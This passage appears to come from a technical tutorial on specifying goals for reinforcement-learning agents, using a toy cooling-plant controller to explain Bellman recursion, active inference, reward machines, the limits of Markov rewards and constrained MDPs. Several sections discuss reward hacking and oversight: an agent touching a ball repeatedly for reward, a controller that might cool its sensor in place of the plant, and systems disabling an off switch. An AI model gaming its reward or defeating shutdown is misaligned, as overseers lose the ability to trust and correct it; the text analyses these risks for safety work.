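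The sums also ignore how rewards are spread out. Ten steps with a reward of 1 each have the same total as one step with 10 and nine with 0. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only how they combined a simulated lunar lander's rewards. With a discounted sum, the lander learned a smooth descent. With the maximum, it fired its engines aggressively and risked crashing, and with the minimum it came down cautiously. When they subtracted the variance from the sum, it stayed in the air, because any landing, good or bad, brings a large reward or penalty that increases the variance.

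### The Bellman recursion on the cooling plant

We can calculate the expected return by working backwards, as Bellman did. An example is the controller that follows its sensor, starting from a normal plant and the memory "ok" with three steps left.

With one step left, the value of each pair is simply the reward for that step. This is 2 if the memory is "ok", 1 if it is "hot" and 0 if the plant has failed. With two steps left, the value is the present reward plus the average of the one-step values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For (N, ok) these probabilities are 0.72, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, so the value is

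$$2 + 0.72 \times 2 + 0.08 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 2 + 0.18 \times 1 = 3.74.$$

Doing the same for the other pairs gives the second column of the table. Another round using the two-step values gives the third.

| Present pair | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (N, ok) | 2 | 3.74 | 5.43 |
| (N, hot) | 1 | 2.90 | 4.66 |
| (H, ok) | 2 | 2.99 | 4.29 |
| (H, hot) | 1 | 2.50 | 4.10 |
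| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if $s$ is the present pair, $r(s)$ the expected reward there and $K$ the transition table of the coupled system, the recursion is

$$V_n(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} K(s' \mid s)\, V_{n-1}(s'), \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The sensor-following controller therefore earns 5.43 on average. A controller that always runs slow earns exactly 3. One that always runs fast averages 5.96, because the plant has a 0.02 probability of failing before the third step, which reduces the expected reward for that step from 2 to 1.96.

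To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, we take the maximum over actions at each stage. If the controller could see the plant's state $x$, the recursion would be

$$V_n(x) = \max_a \Big[ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, V_{n-1}(x') \Big].$$

Over three steps this also gives 5.96, so even a perfect sensor couldn't improve on always running fast. With five steps left, cooling becomes the best action for a hot plant, because there is enough time to benefit from a healthy plant. Cooling is worth about 8.4 and running fast about 8.2. A controller with a noisy sensor can use the same recursion with its belief in place of $x$, although there are far more beliefs than states.

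If there is no last step, the calculation can start from any guess and repeat. With discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds.

The recursion doesn't require adding rewards. Tang and colleagues replace the sum with any rule that can process rewards one at a time, such as the maximum, or the mean if the number of steps is also tracked. When rewards are random, taking the expectation before applying the rule can give a different result from taking it afterward. If two fair coins each give a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the expected maximum is 0.75, but the maximum of the two expected rewards is 0.5.

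### How the horizon and the discount change the ranking

Which of the three controllers is best depends on how far ahead the owner looks. This table gives each controller's expected return from (N, ok), for the same plant and rewards.

| Objective | Always slow | Sensor-following | Always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 | 5.43 | 5.96 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 147 | 30.0 |
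| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 560 | 30.0 |
| No end, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 2 | 3.71 | 3.94 |
| No end, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 10 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| No end, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 132 | 27.1 |
| No end, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 1,000 | 440 | 29.7 |

Always running fast is best for horizons of up to 10 steps. The sensor-following controller is best from 11 to 407 steps, and always running slow is best for longer horizons. A plant that always runs fast lasts 15 steps on average, so it earns no more than about 30 on average, however long the horizon.

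Discounting has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. A failure after 50 steps destroys the same future earnings as a failure now, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts only 0.5% as much. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$, the sensor-following controller scores higher. It keeps the plant running for about 355 steps on average, and by then a reward has less than 3% of its original weight. An engineer who chooses $\gamma$ to make training converge quickly is therefore also choosing how much weight to give late failures.

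The long-run average has the opposite bias. Always running slow scores 1, and the other two score 0 because both eventually break the plant. A plant that fails after 15 steps gets the same score as one that fails after 355, although the difference surely matters to the owner.

### A preferred distribution over observations

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, writes a goal as a probability distribution $g$ over observations. The observations the agent should receive have high probability under $g$. Levine's example is a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is then very surprising, and the creature puts on a coat. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

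$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t E\left[-\log g(o_t)\right] - \sum_t I_\pi(x_t; o_t).$$

The quantity $-\log g(o_t)$ measures how surprising an observation is under the goal distribution $g$. The mutual information $I_\pi(x_t; o_t)$ is how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about the environment's state.

To translate this into utility, set

$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(o_t).$$

The first sum in $\mathcal{F}$ is then $-E[u(\tau)]$, so an agent that minimised only this part would maximise expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility on single observations becomes a distribution if we exponentiate it and rescale. But the information term can't be part of $u$, because it depends on the agent's uncertainty across many possible trajectories and $u$ is a function of a single trajectory.

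The information term can change what the agent does. Suppose the goal for the cooling plant is "ok" with probability 0.8 and "hot" with probability 0.2, and the controller knows that the plant is normal. If it takes a slow step, the sensor reads "ok" 90% of the time and the expected surprise is 0.36 (with natural logarithms). If it takes a fast step, "ok" falls to 74% and the expected surprise rises to 0.58, so on utility alone the controller should run slow. But a slow step is certain to leave the plant normal, so the reading reveals nothing about its condition. A fast step may leave the plant hot, and the expected information gain from the reading is 0.25. The objective rewards the controller for resolving this uncertainty, even though its own action created it. Subtracting the information gain from the expected surprise gives 0.34 for fast and 0.36 for slow, so the controller runs fast.

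*EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, splits the same quantity differently, into *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is the mismatch between the observations the agent expects and the ones it prefers, and ambiguity is the noise in the sensor. In the plant, ambiguity is the same for both actions. Risk is 0.04 for slow and 0.01 for fast, because fast's 74% is closer to the target of 80% than slow's 90%. The controller therefore matches a distribution rather than maximizing the probability of "ok". The scale of the utility also matters, unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If the goal gives "ok" a probability of 0.9 instead, slow is better.

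A goal about observations also creates a safety problem, because a sensor stuck on "ok" would score 0.22, better than either result from a working sensor. The stuck sensor gets this score even though it provides no information. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) puts the preferences on states instead. It keeps the ambiguity term, which favours states that give clear observations, and adds a novelty term for learning the world model's parameters.

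They argue that maximising expected reward doesn't naturally lead an agent to seek information. Such an agent won't seek information for its own sake, but if it plans perfectly over its beliefs, it will still give up immediate reward for information that improves later decisions. As Levine says, the information term is a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. It is useful when exact planning takes too much computation, as it usually does, but the fast step above shows that it can go wrong.

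Nuijten and colleagues also describe a problem with planning by inference, the broader approach in which an agent assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions it must have taken. The agent may then assume good luck as well. If a fast step keeps the plant normal 80% of the time, and the agent assumes that the plant stayed normal, it ignores the 20% risk.

### Goals that depend on the past

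Suppose the plant's owner adds a bonus of 10 after three steps, but only if the plant was never hot. This reward isn't Markov in the plant's state, because a normal final state doesn't show whether the plant overheated earlier and recovered.

The solution is to record in the state whether the plant has ever been hot. The final reward then depends only on the current enlarged state, and the Bellman recursion works again. With one step left, if the plant has never been hot, running slow is worth 1 + 10 = 11, while running fast is worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. If the plant has already been hot, the bonus is lost, and running fast is better because it is worth 2 rather than 1. The plant is currently normal in both cases, so no policy based on the plant's state alone could make the right choice in both.

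A *reward machine* does this bookkeeping systematically. It is a small automaton that reads events from the trajectory, changes state when they occur, and gives rewards according to its state. The machine for the bonus has two states, "clean" and "spoiled". It starts in "clean" and moves permanently to "spoiled" the first time the plant is hot. At the end, it gives a reward of 10 if it is in "clean" and nothing if it is in "spoiled". A machine for "inspect the pump, then the valve, then restart" would need a state for each stage. The planner works with pairs of an environment state and a machine state, so the number of states can double with each extra fact the machine has to track.

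Memory also helps an agent act on some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. If its objective heavily penalises variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state includes the first reward.

This method needs someone to define the events. "The plant was hot" is easy to define, but Murphy's example from the video game Minecraft, "shear the sheep to obtain wool", is much harder to detect from the screen. For that task, researchers trained a model to compare the last few frames with the written goal. The model can handle goals that nobody could turn into an automaton by hand, but it may be wrong about whether the goal was achieved. The cooling plant's controller has a similar problem, because its noisy sensor can't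 show for certain whether the plant has been hot. The controller therefore needs a belief about the automaton's state as well as the plant's.

### The designer's objective and the trained system's

So far the objective has belonged to the owner, and the controller has been a policy to evaluate. Bowling and colleagues make this separation explicit by giving the designer observations that can differ from the agent's. The plant's owner may see an inspection report that the controller never receives, and may care about its contents. The designer then has to send the agent a reward signal that reflects these preferences.

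The written reward may fail to capture what the designer wants. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball, and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The designer can give hints of this kind safely by choosing a function $\Phi$ that scores states and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Touching the ball and letting it go then earns nothing overall, because the terms cancel along the trajectory and leave only a constant. The hints can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but they can't fix a reward that was wrong to begin with.

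A system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt its reward function as its goal, even if that function is perfect. The reward determines how training changes the policy, and the finished system may run without receiving any reward. Levine warns that such a system often doesn't pursue the reward it was trained on, particularly in situations unlike its training, and says that a theory to predict what it will pursue instead would be an important advance.

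Suppose training on the plant's earnings produces the sensor-following controller. It behaves as if it wants high output from a healthy plant, but also as if it wants the sensor to read "ok" and runs the plant fast whenever it does. If an upgrade later lets it cool the sensor instead of the plant, only a controller with the second goal would have a reason to do so. Solving the Bellman recursion for the written reward wouldn't show the owner which goal the controller has, because the recursion finds the best policy for that reward, regardless of which policy training produced.

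## Goals that a reward function cannot express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. If this is true, a designer whose agent pursues the wrong goal just hasn't found the right reward yet. Otherwise, some goals can't be expressed by any reward, and these may include safety requirements.

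### What it means to express a goal

To test the hypothesis, we need a definition of a goal that doesn't already mention reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice divides Bob's possible policies into good ones and bad ones.
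- *An ordering of policies.* Alice ranks some or all of them, for example as great, good and to be avoided.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* Alice might most want Bob to reach a goal safely within 30 steps, and failing that to reach a subgoal within 20.

The environment has finitely many states, and each policy assigns one fixed action to each state. A Markov reward function *expresses* a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. A weaker version lets the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. A reward function expresses an ordering if the returns follow Alice's order.

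### A proof that some goals have no reward

Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, and alternates between day and night whatever its controller does. The owner wants the controller to use the same pump day and night, so that the other stays unworn as a spare, but doesn't mind which. The four policies are AA, BB, AB and BA, with the day's pump written first, and only AA and BB are acceptable.

If the plant starts by day, the day's rewards have a total discounted weight of $D = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots$ and the night's rewards have $N = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \dots$ The four expected returns are therefore

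$$V(AA) = D\,r(\text{day}, A) + N\,r(\text{night}, A)$$
$$V(BB) = D\,r(\text{day}, B) + N\,r(\text{night}, B)$$
$$V(AB) = D\,r(\text{day}, A) + N\,r(\text{night}, B)$$
$$V(BA) = D\,r(\text{day}, B) + N\,r(\text{night}, A).$$

The first two lines together contain each of the four rewards once, with the same weights as the last two lines together. So, whatever the rewards are,

$$V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA).$$

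If AA and BB both beat AB and BA, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no reward function expresses the owner's goal, even in the weaker version.

The same equation prevents a reward function from fully expressing a milder goal, "anything except BB". A reward of 1 for pump A and 0 for pump B ranks the other three policies above BB. But if those three had equal returns, the equation would give BB the same return. The designer therefore has to reward some acceptable policies more than others, even if the owner has no preference among them.

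Abel and colleagues study the mirror image of the pump goal, where the agent must take a different action in each state, and show that no reward function can express it under any transition rule or discount factor. The same argument applies to the pump goal itself, where only AA and BB are acceptable. If either of these is not the best policy, changing its action in one state gives a better policy, which must be AB or BA. That policy would also have to be acceptable, because it scores at least as well as the one it replaced. If AA and BB are both best, then either pump is optimal in either state, so AB and BA are just as good.

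Goals that require consistency tend to fail this test. On a grid, for example, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction", whose four acceptable policies differ in every cell. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random goals in tiny environments are poor evidence of how often people's real goals are inexpressible, but they show that the pump example isn't an isolated case.

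A computer can check whether a reward function can express a particular goal. For each policy, it calculates the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The designer has to know the environment, though. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them.

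The original proof of the 2021 theorem shows only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such a set, which is too strong. If there is only one state, a set of acceptable policies is a list of acceptable actions, and a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest expresses it.

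### Which preferences have a reward

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent preferences over trajectories if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step before two futures can weaken or remove the preference between them but can't reverse it.

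The pump owner's preferences violate the axiom. The owner prefers "A tonight" to "B tonight" after a day with A, but prefers "B tonight" after a day with B. If the owner preferred A tonight with no day before it, adding the step "B by day" would reverse that preference, and if the owner preferred B tonight, adding "A by day" would reverse it. If the owner had no preference, adding either step would create one, which the axiom also forbids.

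A goal that breaks the fifth axiom, which is about memory, may still be sensible, like the pump owner's wish for an unworn spare. Goals that break the other four are harder to call sensible. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 10% chance of failure, and the owner wants the highest average output within that limit. A risky plan fails 20% of the time and produces 10 units on average, while a safe plan never fails and produces 5, so the owner has to choose the safe plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or the plant stays shut. The risky plan now has a 10% overall chance of failure and an average output of 5 units, against 2.5 for the safe plan, so the owner switches to the risky plan.

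This breaks the independence axiom, since the coin and the shutdown are the same for both plans. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a limit on the expected total of another can violate both independence and continuity. A defender of the axioms would say that a failure is no less bad because a coin toss came before it, and that the owner should assign a penalty to failure instead. But a regulator can often state and check a limit more easily than a penalty, and people do write safety standards as limits. The theorem shows what a designer gives up by using a reward, but not whether the designer ought to accept the axioms.

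### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three kinds of goal that designers want. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including stochastic ones, because making only the best policy optimal is too easy. A designer who already knows which action to take in each state can do that with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. In a complex environment, however, training rarely finds the best policy, and the policy it does find depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

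*Multi-objective* goals combine several rewards. Suppose a pumping station can supply only one of two towns at each step, and its owner judges a policy by the town that gets less. Over ten steps, always supplying the same town gives expected totals of 10 and 0, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin at each step gives 5 and 5, so it scores 5. With any Markov reward, the coin-tossing policy would earn the average of what the two constant policies earn, so it couldn't beat both. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if a weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express judging by the worst result, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

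A reward function also cannot, in general, express absolute priority, such as "safety first, and output only to break ties". With finitely many policies, a large enough penalty for accidents can have the same effect. But random policies can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts, so for any finite penalty, some differences in risk are small enough for extra output to outweigh them.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) handles absolute priority by replacing the single reward with a list of numbers, in which later numbers matter only when all earlier ones are tied. Such lists can represent preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory other than continuity. Their optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties of the single-reward case, unlike those for constrained problems. The difficulty is more with the goal itself. If the owner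 of the cooling plant put safety strictly first, the controller could run the plant fast only once, while it still knew that the plant was normal. After that, its noisy sensor could never rule out a hot plant, so the controller would have to run the plant slow forever.

*Risk-sensitive* goals depend on more than the average outcome. Someone might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model this preference with a curve that flattens out, such as the square root of total earnings. An owner who has earned nothing so far then values the certain 5 at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66. With 100 already earned, the values are 10.25 and 10.27, so the owner should take the gamble. The right choice depends on past earnings, which a Markov reward leaves out.

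Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant. Therefore, no second reward can have a return equal to the square root or the logarithm of the first reward's return. The theorem requires the rankings to agree even on trajectories that are impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines the past and a reward with such a return can exist.

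*Modal* goals, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Suppose a cart can go through a door that opens from both sides in one building but locks behind it in another. In either building, a designer who knows how the door works can penalise the cart for entering places with no way back. But the penalty should apply to going through the door only where the door locks, so no single reward for states and actions works in both buildings. The designer has to find all the traps before writing the reward, even though learning how the environment works is often the agent's job.

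Modal goals are useful when the designer doesn't fully trust a simulator. An agent that learns to avoid states from which an accident is possible keeps a margin of error, while one that learns to avoid only the accidents that occur in the simulation may not. Skalse and Abate suggest that research on avoiding side effects also fits this form, since much of it is about getting an agent to keep options open.

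### Seventeen ways to write an objective

A designer who finds Markov rewards too limited might look for a better way to specify goals. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to do so. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether the first formalism can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. The policies may be random but depend only on the current state.

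Five of the 17 can each express a goal that the other four can't. The pump goal, with its four policies, brings out some of the differences:

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Can it express the pump goal? | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised reward | Expected return plus a term for how the agent randomises in each state | No, it still adds up state by state | Take earlier steps into account |
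| Outer nonlinear reward | Any function of the expected return | Yes | Separate two policies with equal expected returns |
| Reward machine | Expected return, with rewards that depend on recorded events | Yes, by recording the last pump | Change its score abruptly when the policy changes slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the trajectory satisfies a logical formula | Yes, "always A or always B" | Give a trajectory any grade except pass or fail |
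| Long-run average | Average reward per step | No, it also adds up state by state | Separate policies that differ only early on |

The outer nonlinear version expresses the pump goal exactly if pump A earns a reward of 1, pump B earns −1, and the owner maximises the *absolute value* of the expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected returns of AA and BB are 10 and −10, while those of AB and BA are about 0.53 and −0.53. However, the Bellman recursion no longer applies, because the best pump at night depends on the choice made by day.

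The abrupt change in the reward machine's row matters for goals with no deadline. A cart that moves towards an exit with probability $p$ at each step is certain to get there eventually if $p > 0$, however small $p$ is, but never gets there if $p = 0$. The probability of satisfying a temporal-logic goal of eventually reaching the exit therefore jumps from 1 to 0 when $p$ reaches zero, while a discounted return falls smoothly as $p$ shrinks.

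Even a utility function over whole trajectories can't express every goal. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a certain trajectory to have at least a 50% chance, with higher chances being no better. A utility high enough to make the agent seek that trajectory also makes a 90% chance better than a 50% one. A function of several expected returns can express this goal. But covering every goal that such functions can express may take a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which is 18 for the little cooling plant. A direct list of which policies are better than which can express any ranking, but only by stating the ranking itself.

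Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism can express everything the others can and is also easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressiveness, but the claim about optimisation is a judgement, because they did not study the computational difficulty of each objective. Some of the results also depend on allowing arbitrary functions that no designer would use.

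Abel and Ho describe the same trade-off in a table that compares 11 "goal languages" by how well they suit computation and what they can express. They list the computational side as unknown for satisficing, in which the agent accepts anything good enough. They rate average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but Subramani and colleagues proved that each can express rankings that the other can't.

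### Larger states, whole histories and approximations

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the pump owner's designer chose too small a state. If the state also records the last pump used, a reward of 1 for using it again solves the problem. Abel and colleagues answer that they take the environment and its states as given. But the modeller chooses what the state contains, so the defender has a point. The pump proof applies to a goal paired with a particular description of the world, and it no longer applies if that description includes the last pump used.

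For two pumps, this remedy only increases the number of states from two to four. But as with reward machines, each further fact can double the number of states, and the agent has to learn what to do in every one.

Some of these goals can be expressed as rewards once a single number is added to the state. For the owner who values earnings by their square root, that number is total earnings so far, $c$. The reward for earning $x$ more is then $\sqrt{c + x} - \sqrt{c}$, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops a general method of this kind. The method adds a running total, called the *stock*, to the state and tracks the probability distribution of future returns instead of only their average. It can optimise expected utilities and trade constraint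 violations against expected return. Abel and Ho add the example of keeping a total within a given range.

The trade-off between expressiveness and ease is less stark than the comparison of 17 formalisms suggests, because many risk-sensitive goals need only one more number in the state, the stock, and a modified form of dynamic programming. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove performance bounds for the goals their method can optimise. They also show that, even with the stock in the state, classic dynamic programming can't optimise everything that the distributional version can.

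A more general reply is to let the reward depend on the entire history. Such a reward always exists for preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Bowling and colleagues point out that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute it. The cooling plant's controller has two speeds and two possible readings, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories after 20 steps. A learning agent would almost never see the same history twice, so it would have to guess which ones are alike.

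The last reply is that an approximate reward may be good enough. For the pumps, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B makes AA the best policy, and AA is acceptable. But this reward also ranks AB above BB, so if training stops early, the controller could have moved from BB, which is acceptable, to AB, which is not, and increased its reward by doing so. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by approximating in this way. The answer surely depends on how good the optimiser is, which makes it hard to rely on an approximation before training has finished.

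### Safety requirements on the wrong side of the line

A Markov reward fails to capture some safety requirements only because the state omits relevant facts about the past. Examples are "get approval before each payment", "spend no more than $1,000 in total" and "never delete the original after deleting the backup". Once the state records the approval, the spending or the deletion, the reward can penalise violations. The designer has to identify which facts to record, but these requirements do not refute the reward hypothesis.

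Memory doesn't help a reward function express a requirement such as "the chance of a serious accident must stay below 1%", because a complete record of a trajectory shows whether an accident happened but not how probable it was. The same is true of a limit on the expected error rate for any group of users, and of absolute priority for safety. A designer who uses a reward for these requirements has to replace them with penalties. If the penalty for an accident is 1,000, the agent will accept an extra 1% risk for any gain above 10. The accident rate then depends on how much reward the agent can gain by taking risks, so an upgrade that doubles the plant's output may raise the rate even if the reward function stays the same.

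Modal goals, which are requirements about what people or the agent could do, are even harder to express. Examples are "the operators can always shut the system down" and "every change can be undone". A designer who knows one way to disable the off switch can represent it in the state and penalise it, but would have to do the same for every other way, in every environment where the system might run. If the operators never press the switch during training, a system with a working switch and one with a disconnected switch can produce the same observations and actions, so a reward based only on those would give both systems the same score.

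## Writing limits on behaviour as constraints

A designer who can't turn a safety requirement into a reward can state it separately as a *constraint*, which trajectories must meet always, on average or with a stated probability. The objective then ranks only the *feasible* policies, those that meet the constraint. For example, the cooling plant's owner might still want as much output as possible, but only from controllers with at most a 1% chance of breaking the plant.

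Safety engineers often treat limits on behaviour as constraints. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes a systems engineering account that treats safety as a control problem and attributes accidents to inadequate enforcement of constraints. Separating the limit from the goal is also practical because they often come from different people. The owner knows what output is worth, while a regulator decides how much risk the neighbours should bear. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an online post, adds that many problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, such as the safety, efficiency and comfort of a self-driving car.

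### Four strengths of limit

Suppose an agent can go left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or go right, after which it earns nothing and does no more damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses this example to compare two limits on total damage. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If total damage only has to average 5 or less, an agent that can't keep count does best by going left with probability 5/6 at every step.

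Both policies earn 5 on average and do 5 units of damage on average. But the random one does more than 5 units in a third of its runs. The table applies four limits of different strength to them, with $C$ for the total damage in a run:

| Limit | In symbols | Left exactly five times | Left with probability 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at most 5 | $E[C] \le 5$ | 5, meets it | 5, meets it |
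| The chance of more than 5 is at most 10% | $\Pr(C > 5) \le 0.1$ | 0%, meets it | 33%, breaks it |
| The worst tenth of runs average at most 5 | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 5$ | 5, meets it | 17.6, breaks it |
| Never more than 5 | $\Pr(C > 5) = 0$ | Meets it | Breaks it |

The third row uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share of cases. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) borrows this measure from finance. A limit on it also implies the two limits above it in the table, because the overall average can't exceed the average of the worst tenth, and if more than a tenth of runs exceeded 5, the worst tenth would average more than 5. The limit "never more than 5" implies all three of these limits.

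Meeting a limit on the average doesn't guarantee meeting a limit on the chance of a violation, or vice versa. A policy that does no damage in 99.5% of runs and 2,000 units in the rest would easily meet the 10% limit, although its average is 10. The reverse case, where the average is acceptable but individual runs exceed the limit, matters for agents that spend money or computing time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly require each request to stay within budget. An agent that spends $0.50 on each of nine requests and $5.50 on the tenth averages $1 per request, but the tenth exceeds a $1 budget.

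Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and show how some can replace others. For example, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is never more than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A designer can therefore keep the chance within a limit by applying that limit to the expected number, which is easier to work with. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about suitable costs in general, but notes that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. The limit on the expected value is usually stricter, so it may rule out policies that meet the original limit.

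Checking "never" also requires different information from checking the other three. In a finite model over a fixed number of steps, an engineer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. An error in those probabilities doesn't affect the conclusion, but a missing transition can make it false.

### Maximising output under a limit

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. In terms of reward, a *constrained MDP* asks for

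$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit.

To fit the cooling plant into this form, we charge a cost of 1 when the plant fails and nothing afterwards. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, because the plant can fail only once. Over three steps, the three controllers have these results:

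| Controller | Expected output | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 3 | 0 |
| Sensor-following | 5.43 | 0.45% |
| Always fast | 5.96 | 5.4% |

If the plant always runs fast, it has a 20% chance of being hot after one step and a 34% chance after two. When hot, it has a 10% chance of failing on the next step, so the total probability of failure is 2% + 3.4% = 5.4%. Under the sensor-following controller, the plant can fail only if it is hot while the sensor reads "ok". The probability of this is 2% after one step and 2.52% after two, so the total probability of failure is a tenth of their sum, or 0.45%.

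With a limit of 1%, the sensor-following controller is the best of the three. It uses less than half of the permitted risk, so the owner can earn slightly more by choosing a controller at random before the plant starts. If always-fast has probability $w$ and sensor-following has the rest, the limit is

$$0.054\,w + 0.00452\,(1 - w) \le 0.01.$$

The largest $w$ that satisfies this is about 0.11. The mixture then has exactly a 1% chance of failure and earns 5.49 on average.

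A controller can do better still by randomising only where the extra risk adds the most output. The best policy follows its sensor, except that if the two readings were "ok" and then "hot", it runs the third step fast with probability 0.38. Its risk is also exactly 1%, and its output is 5.51. No deterministic controller that meets the limit can beat plain sensor-following, even if it remembers every reading, because any fast step worth adding would take the risk above 1%.

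Many problems besides this example require randomisation, but only a little. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a controller with $K$ limits on long-run averages never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted sums. The plant has one limit, and its best controller randomises after one particular pair of readings.

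Bellman's method of working backwards no longer finds the answer directly. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that the Bellman equations may fail once there is a constraint. In the plant, whether the controller can take a fast step after "ok" and then "hot" without exceeding the limit depends on how much risk it would have taken had the readings been different. The usual solution is again linear programming, but the unknowns are now the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the limit is one more linear inequality.

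Randomising is hard to defend in many applications. The 2020 post on constrained MDPs mentions websites and self-driving cars, where people will ask why chance decided the outcome. The plant's regulator might object that, with the mixture, about one plant in nine always runs fast, and an inspector who visits one of these after the draw will find a 5.4% risk. The owner could insist on a deterministic controller, which lowers output by only 0.08 units here. But the post shows that this restriction can lead to much worse results in other problems. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem.

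### Turning the limit into a price

The *Lagrangian* replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \,\big].$$

If a policy breaks the limit, raising $\lambda$ can make its score as low as we like. If it meets the limit, its lowest score is its ordinary return, which it gets at $\lambda = 0$, or at any $\lambda$ if it meets the limit exactly. The policy with the highest lowest score is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

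Engineers find this attractive because, with $\lambda$ fixed, the problem has an ordinary reward function again. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that any existing policy optimisation method can then maximise it. The remaining question is what value $\lambda$ should take.

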